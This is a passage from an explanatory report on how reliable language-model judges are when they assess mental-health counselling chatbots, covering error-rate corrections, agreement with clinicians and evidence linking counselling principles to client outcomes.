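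Examples rated by experts show the judge what clinicians count as a fault. They are worth including, but one example per fault is not enough. The CounselBench judges had that many, with professionals' comments, and still did poorly. The experiment had no version without examples, so it doesn't show how much they helped.

Keeping a model from judging its own replies removes the most obvious source of favouritism, and the service should exclude related models as judges too. These exclusions don't correct general leniency. The judges in MentalAlign-70k were lenient even though the analysis excluded their scores for their own replies.

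Using a panel of judges helps somewhat. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote reduced self-preference without eliminating it. Jain and colleagues found that letting a minority of judges reject an item worked better against leniency than a majority vote. Their 14 judges caught 19.2% of invalid feedback by simple majority. When four votes were enough to reject an item, they caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of valid feedback. The panel still missed more than two thirds of the invalid feedback, and the researchers needed human labels to choose the four-vote threshold.

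### Correcting a pass rate

If a service knows how often its judge errs, it can correct the overall pass rate. Suppose the judge passes 80% of a chatbot's replies. Clinicians have labelled a sample, and the judge passed 95% of the replies they called good and 40% of those they called bad. If *t* is the true share of good replies, the judge's passes consist of good replies it rightly passed and bad ones it wrongly passed:

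0.80 = 0.95 × t + 0.40 × (1 − t)

Solving for *t* gives:

t = (0.80 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40) = 0.73

So about 73% of the replies are good, not 80%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula this way and traces it to Rogan and Gladen (1978). *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the same formula for failure rates and notes that it assumes the judge does better than guessing.

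The correction applies to the total, not to single replies. Out of 1,000 replies, the judge passes about 691 good ones and 109 bad ones, and the formula can't be used to tell which ones are bad. The correction is therefore useful for comparing chatbots, but it doesn't help when the judge checks replies before clients see them.

The result is also only as precise as the error rates. If the 40% was measured on 50 bad replies, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 26% to 54%, and the corrected pass rate could be from 63% to 78%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting a confidence interval with the corrected figure, and offers a method for choosing which items people should label to narrow the interval.

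*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when a judge barely distinguishes good replies from bad ones. If a judge passes 96% of good replies and 75% of bad ones, the correction divides by the difference, 0.21, so a one-point change in the observed pass rate moves the corrected rate by almost five points.

*Catching One in Five* points out that a lenient judge's report of no failures is especially weak evidence. If a judge catches one failure in five and finds none in 50 replies, the true failure rate could still be as high as 29%.

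#### Why the error rates must come from similar conversations

The share of bad replies that a judge passes depends on what is wrong with them. Suppose it passes 20% of replies with blunt, unrequested advice and 60% of replies with subtler faults. If the labelled sample contains equal numbers of each, the overall figure is 40%. If a new chatbot makes only subtle mistakes, however, the judge will pass 60% of its bad replies. Suppose the judge also passes 95% of the chatbot's good replies and 80% of its replies overall. The true share of good replies is then (0.80 − 0.60) / (0.95 − 0.60), or 57%, but a service using the 40% figure from the labelled sample would calculate 73%.

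Self-preference can have the same effect, since a judge may pass more bad replies from one chatbot than from another. Differences in leniency can too. In CounselBench, for example, GPT-5 underrated Llama's answers and overrated the therapists'.

Error rates sometimes carry over. Jain and colleagues assumed that each judge had the same error rates for every model it judged. With human labels for five models, they estimated the share of valid feedback to within 1.2%. But all the models did the same task on the same programs. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to comparisons of scientific reviews, but its labelled sample contained no pairs of human reviews. The paper calls the assumption that the error rates still hold for such pairs "plausible but untested".

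A counselling service should therefore have clinicians label replies from the chatbot it is assessing, in conversations with the kind of clients it serves. It needs separate error rates for each criterion question, because leniency varies so much between attributes. It also needs a new sample of labelled replies whenever the judge or the chatbot changes.

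## Agreement with clinicians and what it shows about validity

The formula for correcting a pass rate treats clinicians' labels as the truth. Most validation studies do too, since researchers show that a judge agrees with clinicians and conclude that people can rely on its verdicts. For a counselling service, that conclusion needs four premises:

1. The judge gives the verdicts that clinicians would give.
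2. Clinicians agree with one another, so there is a shared standard to match.
3. The principles cover what matters in counselling.
4. Clients do better when counsellors' replies meet the principles.

Comparing a judge with several clinicians tests premises 1 and 2, but it cannot show that the principles are complete or that following them helps anyone.

### Do judges match clinicians?

In June 2026, Bentley and colleagues published the most detailed test of a mental-health judge, using VERA-MH, the benchmark for suicide risk. They wrote ten user profiles, had three language models play each one, and ran every combination with three chatbots (GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro), producing 90 conversations of up to 20 turns. Six licensed clinicians with 8 to 21 years' experience rated the chatbots without knowing which one they were reading. Three clinicians rated each conversation. They used a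 30-item form, trained on it beforehand and received feedback after every 30 conversations. Four language-model judges used the same items and instructions.

| Comparison | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with one another | 0.77 |
| Each judge with the clinicians' majority rating | 0.77 to 0.82 |
| GPT-4o and the clinicians, all as single raters | 0.76 |
| The four judges with one another | 0.78 |
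| Each judge with itself, over five runs | 0.92 to 0.98 |

The majority view of three clinicians is easier to match than one clinician's rating because it cancels some individual errors, so the second row does not show that the judges outdid the clinicians. Comparing single ratings is fairer. GPT-4o differed from a single clinician in 232 of 1,350 comparisons (17.2%), about as often as two clinicians differed from each other (229 of 1,350, or 17.0%).

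The judges did less well at finding the worst failures. A majority of clinicians gave the rating "high potential for harm" 106 times, and the judges agreed in 82 to 90 of those cases (77% to 85%). That is far better than in CounselBench, where the best judge found 3 of 111 toxic sentences, but a service that relied on such a judge would still miss about one dangerous failure in five or six.

GPT-4o also differed from the clinicians in what it gave the worst rating for, although it used that rating about as often (22% of ratings against 24%). The clinicians gave it in 37 of 270 ratings on respecting the limits of an AI, 27 of them because the chatbot had diagnosed the user. GPT-4o gave it in 3 of 90, one of them for a diagnosis. The totals stayed close because GPT-4o was slightly stricter than the clinicians on guidance to human care. A service with a rule like principle (d), which bans diagnostic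 terms, would therefore learn little from the overall figures about how well GPT-4o applies that rule.

Pooling the five dimensions may also have raised the alphas. Suppose two raters use only the best and worst ratings. On one dimension, each gives the worst rating to a random 10% of conversations, and on another, to a random 90%. Within each dimension they agree on 82% of conversations, the rate expected by chance. When the two dimensions are pooled, each rater uses both ratings equally often, so chance agreement falls to 50% and kappa is (0.82 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.64. This kappa reflects only the raters' shared recognition that chatbots usually pass on the first dimension and fail on the second. In VERA-MH, 87% of the clinicians' worst ratings fell on two of the five dimensions, so part of the 0.77 probably comes from this effect. Bentley and colleagues report that agreement on single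 dimensions varied and had wider confidence intervals.

Bentley and colleagues and all six clinicians work for Spring Health, the company that developed VERA-MH. The researchers acknowledge that a shared workplace culture and shared rules on risk may have increased agreement. They also tested an earlier version of the benchmark. Belli and colleagues describe the current version, which has 100 user profiles instead of ten and gives the judge one question at a time. They cite the earlier agreement figures in its support, but the new version needs its own validation.

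#### Matching people who barely agree

*MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a judge of whole therapy conversations. Three chatbots each talked to 20 simulated patients. Four psychologists and the judge then scored the 60 conversations from 1 to 6 on five qualities, including clinical competence and the therapeutic relationship.

The researchers compared rankings with Kendall's tau. Leaving ties aside, tau is the share of pairs of conversations that two raters put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. The judge's tau with the average psychologist was 0.38. Each psychologist's tau with the average of the other three ranged from 0.16 to 0.40, so the judge did about as well as a fifth psychologist might have.

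That is a low bar, because a tau of 0.38 means the same order for only about 69% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. For the two psychologists who agreed least, tau was 0.12, or about 56% of pairs. Pombal and colleagues call agreement between people moderate to high, but by a standard from machine translation research. When experts agree this loosely, a judge can match them and still not be much use for assessing a single conversation.

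#### When agreement is nearly perfect

Kamaleddin and colleagues report much higher figures for their judge of simulated trainees. Its intraclass correlation with the human consensus was 0.96 for MI and 0.93 for cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which works on unhelpful thoughts and habits. But the human raters scored only ten sessions for each method. The researchers also made each simulated trainee clearly novice, intermediate or expert, and raters easily agree on differences that large. The figures mostly don't measure agreement with clinicians, because only three of the 16 raters were physicians experienced in the two methods and the other 13 came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.

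Agreement also depends on the kind of criterion. Genovese and colleagues review a study by Diekmann and colleagues in which five open models judged 1,080 answers to patients' medical questions, choosing between two or three labels on each criterion. On average, the models matched the experts' label 99% of the time on grammar, 70% on the extent of possible harm and 49% on empathy. An overall agreement figure can therefore be high because many of the criteria are easy to judge.

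#### What detailed guidelines add

An older study shows how much the instructions can help. For *Understanding the Therapeutic Relationship between Counselors and Clients in Online Text-based Counseling*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2024) collected 859 text sessions between nine counsellors and 82 real clients. They studied the working alliance, meaning how far counsellor and client agree on goals and methods and trust each other. Three experts scored 79 of the sessions from 1 to 5 on 12 questions, and GPT-4 scored the same sessions with different instructions.

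| Instructions to GPT-4 | Average correlation with the experts |
|---|---|
| The questions alone | 0.39 |
| The same general wording for the five scores on every question | 0.39 |
| A separate description of each score for each question | 0.50 |
| The same descriptions, with evidence from the text required | 0.50 |

Descriptions of what to look for in the text helped the model, while general wording such as "some evidence for" made almost no difference. The descriptions had also helped people. Agreement among four guideline developers rose from 0.53 to 0.66 as they revised the descriptions over three rounds.

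Repeatable scores were again not always accurate. GLM-4, a Chinese model, gave almost identical scores each time (an intraclass correlation above 0.99), but the correlation between its scores and the experts' never exceeded 0.47. All these models are now old, so the comparison between instructions is more useful than the scores themselves.

### Why two studies of safety disagree

The VERA-MH results suggest that judges can assess safety nearly as well as clinicians. Badawi and colleagues' results on MentalAlign-70k suggest that they can't, since the judges' consistency with experts on safety was only 0.26 to 0.69. The two studies asked for different things:

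| | VERA-MH | MentalAlign-70k |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Conversations of up to 20 turns, mostly with users at some risk of suicide | Single replies to messages about mental health |
| Scoring | 30 items describing particular behaviours, which lead to one of four ratings | Safety from 1 to 5 |
| Human raters | Six clinicians from one company, with joint training and feedback between batches | Three experts with psychiatric training |
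| Experts' view of the material | Worst rating given 24% of the time | Average safety score of about 4.7 |
| What the figure compares | One dimension of one conversation at a time, pooled over five dimensions | Average safety scores of nine chatbots |

The task and the scoring probably matter most. A judge in VERA-MH has to check whether the chatbot asked a direct question about suicidal thoughts or named a crisis line, which a reader can find in the text. A judge asked for a safety score has to decide what counts as unsafe, how serious it is and which number fits.

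The chatbots in VERA-MH also failed on safety far more often, so raters had large differences to agree on. Experts considered nearly all the chatbots in MentalAlign-70k safe, so there was little difference in safety to rank.

The studies also use different units of analysis, which further complicates the comparison. MentalAlign-70k averages scores over 1,000 conversations, which should favour the judge, but this leaves only nine averages to compare. VERA-MH does not average out errors on single conversations, but it benefits from pooling its dimensions. Nobody has run the same judges on the same conversations with both methods, so the effect of each difference is unknown.

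For a service, there is much better evidence for asking the judge whether a reply contains a direct question about safety than for asking it to rate the reply's safety.

### Do clinicians agree with one another?

Clinicians in the VERA-MH study all agreed on 336 of 450 ratings, or about 75%. The most common disagreement between two clinicians was also the starkest, with one choosing "best practice" and the other "high potential for harm". This happened in 63 of the 229 disagreements.

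The form itself can cause such clashes, because a single item can decide between the best rating and the worst. Suppose a chatbot asks, "Are you going to be all right tonight?" One clinician may count that as a question about safety and another may not, so they give opposite ratings even though their opinions of the reply are close. An example of what counts as a question about safety would settle such a case.

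Other disagreements are more fundamental. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 replies by four chatbots to invented messages about mental health, scoring each reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors. Before rating, they spent 90 minutes going through the scales and practising together.

Agreement among the psychiatrists was poor on every factor. The intraclass correlation for a single psychiatrist ranged from 0.09 for boundaries and disclaimers to 0.30 for active listening. They disagreed most on replies that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, where a wrong verdict could do the most harm, and least on replies about ADHD.

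#### Error or a difference of outlook?

The most generous psychiatrist scored above the strictest in 52% of comparisons and below in 15%. Carelessness alone would have made these figures about equal. Jafari and colleagues interviewed all three psychiatrists afterwards and found that each had a different outlook. One asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. Another cared most about whether it would keep the person talking and lead them to seek help. The third looked for cultural context and for honesty about what an AI can't do.

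The psychiatrists' differences in outlook affected their scores for boundaries. The third psychiatrist gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies because those replies did not explicitly remind the user that they came from an AI and not a professional. The first was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. The first gave 170 replies a 4, and the third gave 163 of those a 2. Krippendorff's alpha for this factor was −0.20. A negative alpha means that two scores for the same reply differed more, on average, than two scores drawn at random from the whole set, which happens when raters keep to different parts of the scale.

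These differences are clearly systematic, but they may not come from schools of therapy. The study had only three psychiatrists, each representing one outlook, so it can't separate a school's influence from a personal habit. They rated every reply only once, so we don't know how often each would have contradicted themselves if they had rated the replies again. People who explain their scores afterwards may also make them sound more principled than they were.

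Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion would help, since it might only produce conformity. Narrower questions should help, at least for boundaries. All three psychiatrists could probably agree on the answers to "Does the reply remind the user that it comes from an AI?" and "Does the reply suggest professional help?" The service still has to choose which of the two to require before it writes the list. Empathy is harder to divide into narrower questions, and the most generous and the strictest psychiatrist were 1.24 points apart on it on average.

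Under VERA-MH's rules, a chatbot that never reminds the user that it is an AI is "suboptimal", so a clinician who considers the reminder unnecessary still has to mark the chatbot down. The high agreement (an alpha of 0.77) therefore shows that trained clinicians can apply the form consistently, but they might not have chosen the same rules themselves. The counselling experts in the Japanese study, who had no joint training, agreed far less.

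#### What disagreement does to the judge's score

Noise in human ratings limits how closely any judge can match them. Suppose a single clinician's scores have a reliability of 0.25, meaning that a quarter of their variation reflects real differences between replies and the rest is independent noise. A judge that always gave the right score would correlate with that clinician's scores at only √0.25, or 0.50. Averaging the scores of three such clinicians raises the reliability to (3 × 0.25) / (1 + 2 × 0.25), or 0.50, and the highest possible correlation to √0.50, or 0.71. A modest correlation may therefore reflect noise in the clinicians' ratings as much as errors by the judge.

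The calculation assumes that a right score exists and that clinicians' scores vary around it. If two psychiatrists apply different standards and one gives a reply a 2 while the other gives it a 4, the average is 3, a score that neither would defend. Training or testing a judge on such averages holds it to a standard that no clinician uses. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their outlook before they start rating, keeping their ratings separate where they differ, and having a person judge replies on the most disputed topics.

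A counselling service should have at least two clinicians independently label the same few dozen replies, and calculate their agreement on each criterion question before comparing their labels with the judge's. If the clinicians disagree because they read a word differently, the question needs a definition or an example. A better judge won't resolve disagreements about what a counsellor should do.

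### What do the principles leave out?

Clinicians and model judges can agree perfectly about a reply and still overlook its later effects or how it would affect a particular patient. One psychiatrist whom Jafari and colleagues interviewed pointed out that telling someone "you're doing fine" might feel supportive now but delay treatment for years. Another said that the same reply could be perfect for one patient and harmful for another, and that each rater has to imagine the person receiving it.

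#### Timing and the course of a session

Some faults appear only over several turns. A counsellor who asks "May I make a suggestion?" before each of ten suggestions passes principle (b) ten times, but the client may well find the conversation exhausting. Belli and colleagues judge whole conversations because a reply that is harmless once can become harmful when the chatbot keeps repeating it, and because users may hint at suicidal thoughts only after many turns.

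The psychologists in the *MindEval* study described faults of this kind. One complained that the chatbot kept patients in their comfort zone and avoided deeper emotional work. Another said that chatbots supplied every solution without first asking for the patient's ideas. Each reply in such a conversation could still name a feeling, ask permission and use short sentences. The chatbots' scores also fell considerably when conversations grew from 20 turns to 40, which a test of single replies would not reveal.

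Other aspects of counselling, such as changes in the alliance between counsellor and client, emerge over weeks. The real clients whom Li and colleagues studied attended about ten sessions each. By GPT-4's ratings, the alliance stayed the same or weakened for nearly half the pairs, and it rose by a full level for fewer than 3%. Simulated conversations rarely last long enough to test for such changes. Pombal and colleagues acknowledge that theirs don't show how a relationship breaks down and recovers, which therapists call rupture and repair. One annotator could not recall any big ruptures in them.

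#### Culture and silence

A reply that suits one community may be wrong for another, as the third psychiatrist in Jafari and colleagues' study insisted. Principle (a) is based on the assumption that clients want their feelings named, but some may find that intrusive. All three psychiatrists trained in the United States, so even their disagreements may cover only part of the range of clinicians' views.

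VERA-MH leaves most of this out. Its current user profiles have no category for race, and the model playing the user isn't given the profile's name, because Belli and colleagues wanted to prevent stereotyped behaviour. This is sensible, but it means the benchmark can't show whether a chatbot serves some communities worse than others. The version that Bentley and colleagues validated also had no users under 18.

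Silence is harder still to judge. In a spoken session, a counsellor may pause so that the client can think, or a client may go quiet because a question hurt. A plain transcript shows neither kind of silence. In text counselling, the nearest equivalent is the time between messages, which a judge can't see unless the service includes timestamps. Even with timestamps, a judge scoring replies against a list of questions can't credit a counsellor who rightly waited. VERA-MH evaluates only the chatbot's text, so it also leaves out pop-ups, timers and any handover to a human outside the conversation.

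#### Simulated and real clients

Most of these tests use simulated clients, and clinicians notice that they differ from real ones. Clinicians in the VERA-MH study gave the simulated users a median of 3 for realistic communication, on a scale from 1 to 5. How openly the users talked about their distress matched the researchers' intention in only 36.5% of ratings. This is a problem for a test of suicide risk, because the risk is hardest to recognise in people who only hint at it.

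Pombal and colleagues' annotators found the simulated patients too easy to work with, because they shared information quickly and accepted suggestions at once. When the researchers compared messages from a simulated patient with messages from psychologists playing the same patients, most of the messages in which the patient did not immediately agree or engage came from the psychologists. Principle (b) looks unimportant when a client is agreeable, because the client never resists unrequested advice.

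Li and colleagues used real clients but screened out people with severe depression, anxiety or psychiatric symptoms. *MindEval* leaves out imminent self-harm and other high-risk situations. Neither study can therefore show how a judge performs on conversations with the clients a counselling service worries about most.

### Do clients do better when counsellors follow the principles?

Psychotherapy researchers have studied this question for decades with human raters. They distinguish adherence, or how far a therapist does what the method prescribes, from competence, or how skilfully the therapist does it. Integrity combines the two and usually also requires the therapist to avoid techniques from other methods. Most criterion questions measure adherence. Principle (b), for instance, requires the counsellor to ask permission but not to do it skilfully.

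*Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes* (Power, Noble and colleagues, 2022) combined 62 studies in which trained raters had assessed recordings or transcripts of therapy. The table gives the average correlation with clients' outcomes and its 95% confidence interval. The last column covers studies that accounted for differences between therapists, some of whom get better results whatever method they use.

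| What raters measured | Studies that ignored differences between therapists | Studies that modelled them |
|---|---|---|
| Adherence | 0.06 (−0.03 to 0.16), 37 samples | 0.04 (−0.18 to 0.25), 8 samples |
| Competence | 0.17 (0.07 to 0.26), 32 samples | 0.03 (−0.15 to 0.21), 7 samples |
| Integrity | 0.15 (0.06 to 0.23), 4 samples | 0.23 (0.01 to 0.43), 3 samples |

Adherence has no clear link with outcomes. Competence has a small one, but this may be partly because the ratings also pick up how warm or persuasive therapists are. In the few studies that modelled differences between therapists, the link almost disappears, though the interval is wide enough to include 0.17. The results for integrity are more encouraging, but they come from seven samples, and the studies defined integrity differently.

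A correlation of 0.17 explains only about 3% of the variation in outcomes, but a real effect of that size would be worth having. In an idealised case where half of all clients improve, it would mean that 58.5% improve with the more competent half of therapists and 41.5% with the less competent half. A correlation of 0.06 would give 53% and 47%.

Other reviews mostly agree. According to Power and colleagues, Webb and colleagues found correlations of 0.02 for adherence and 0.07 for competence in 2010, neither of them significant. In therapy with children, Collyer and colleagues found a small but significant correlation of 0.096 for adherence in 2019. More recently, *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy*, a meta-analysis of humanistic therapy, found that adherence did not affect how well humanistic therapy did against other therapies.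 In a 2024 study of routine psychiatric care, covered in ConsultantLive's *Study Finds No Link Between Therapist CBT Skill and Patient Outcomes*, Bergvall and colleagues found no support for the idea that more use of CBT techniques or greater competence would improve patients' outcomes.

#### Why a weak correlation is not proof of no effect

Many of these studies come from clinical trials, where researchers train and supervise therapists until they all follow the manual. If nearly every therapist asks permission before advising, there are too few exceptions to learn much about whether asking helps. Raters also scored only about a third of each client's sessions on average.

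Therapists also respond to their clients. A therapist may apply a method more strictly when a client isn't improving, which would hide any benefit of the method. A cooperative client who was going to improve anyway can also make a therapist look competent, which would exaggerate the benefit.

The relationship between competence and outcomes may not be a straight line either. *The influence of therapy quality on outcomes from behavioural activation* cites a study of CBT by Branson and colleagues, who found that outcomes did not rise steadily with competence, but that the most competent tenth of therapists had better results and the least competent tenth had worse ones. If that holds elsewhere, a judge could help identify very poor counselling even though small differences in its scores mean nothing.

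Power and colleagues' averages may be a poor guide to text counselling about drinking, as in the running example. They found a negative link between competence and outcomes in treatments for substance use, although they did not test directly whether this link differed from the link for other conditions. They also excluded therapy by internet or telephone.

#### Evidence from motivational interviewing

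MI researchers have a more specific theory, in which the counsellor's behaviour brings out change talk, which then leads to change. *Mechanisms of Motivational Interviewing for Antiretroviral Medication Adherence in People with HIV* summarises a meta-analysis that tested both steps in studies of alcohol, drugs, gambling, diet and other behaviour.

Counsellors who used more MI-consistent methods heard much more change talk, as the theory predicts, but also more sustain talk, the client's arguments for staying the same. Change talk's share of all change and sustain talk predicted whether clients changed, but the amount of change talk did not. MI-consistent methods were only weakly linked to that share. The meta-analysis found no support for the relational part of the theory, which includes empathy.

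Principle (b) has some indirect support. MI-inconsistent behaviour, which includes advising and confronting, was correlated with more sustain talk, and more sustain talk was correlated with slightly worse outcomes. The combined effect would be very small, however. If both correlations were 0.2, and this behaviour affected outcomes only through sustain talk, its correlation with outcomes would be 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. Sustain talk may also cause the behaviour, since a client who argues against change may prompt the counsellor to give advice.

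The subject of a counsellor's question may matter more than its form. *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Medication Adherence* analysed 66 sessions with people who had schizophrenia. Motivational interviewing recommends affirmations and statements emphasising the patient's control, but both led to a neutral remark nine times out of ten. Change talk usually followed questions and reflections about taking the medication. Questions about not taking it led to sustain talk 58% of the time and change talk 8%. A criterion such as "Does the counsellor ask an open question?" would pass questions about taking the medication and questions about not taking it alike.

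#### Judges' scores and clients' own reports

Li and colleagues provide rare evidence linking a model judge's scores to how real clients say they are doing. They had GPT-4 rate the alliance in the sessions that the experts had not scored, and compared its ratings with clients' reports of their wellbeing, relationships and daily life. The correlations were about 0.30, higher than anything in Power and colleagues' table, but the two sets of results are hard to compare. Clients who already feel better may get on better with their counsellor, and the 82 clients contributed many sessions each. The judge was also rating a relationship between two people, which a list of rules for the counsellor only partly covers.

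VERA-MH and *MindEval* both acknowledge that they lack comparable evidence. A randomised trial could test the principles directly by assigning clients to the same counselling chatbot with or without the judge's revisions and comparing an outcome such as how much the clients drink. If the judge's scores rose but the drinking didn't change, the principles would be measuring something other than how much the replies help clients.

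Principle (c) doesn't depend on such a trial. Suicide is too rare for a study of ordinary size to link it to the wording of a counsellor's reply, so the rules in VERA-MH are based on clinical guidelines, earlier research and expert advice. Agreement with clinicians is weaker support here than it seems, because a meta-analysis cited by Jafari and colleagues found clinicians only marginally better than chance at predicting suicide risk. But a counsellor can ask a client about safety without predicting anything. A service can also defend principle (b) by arguing that clients are entitled to decide whether they want advice, even if asking them never changes how much they drink.
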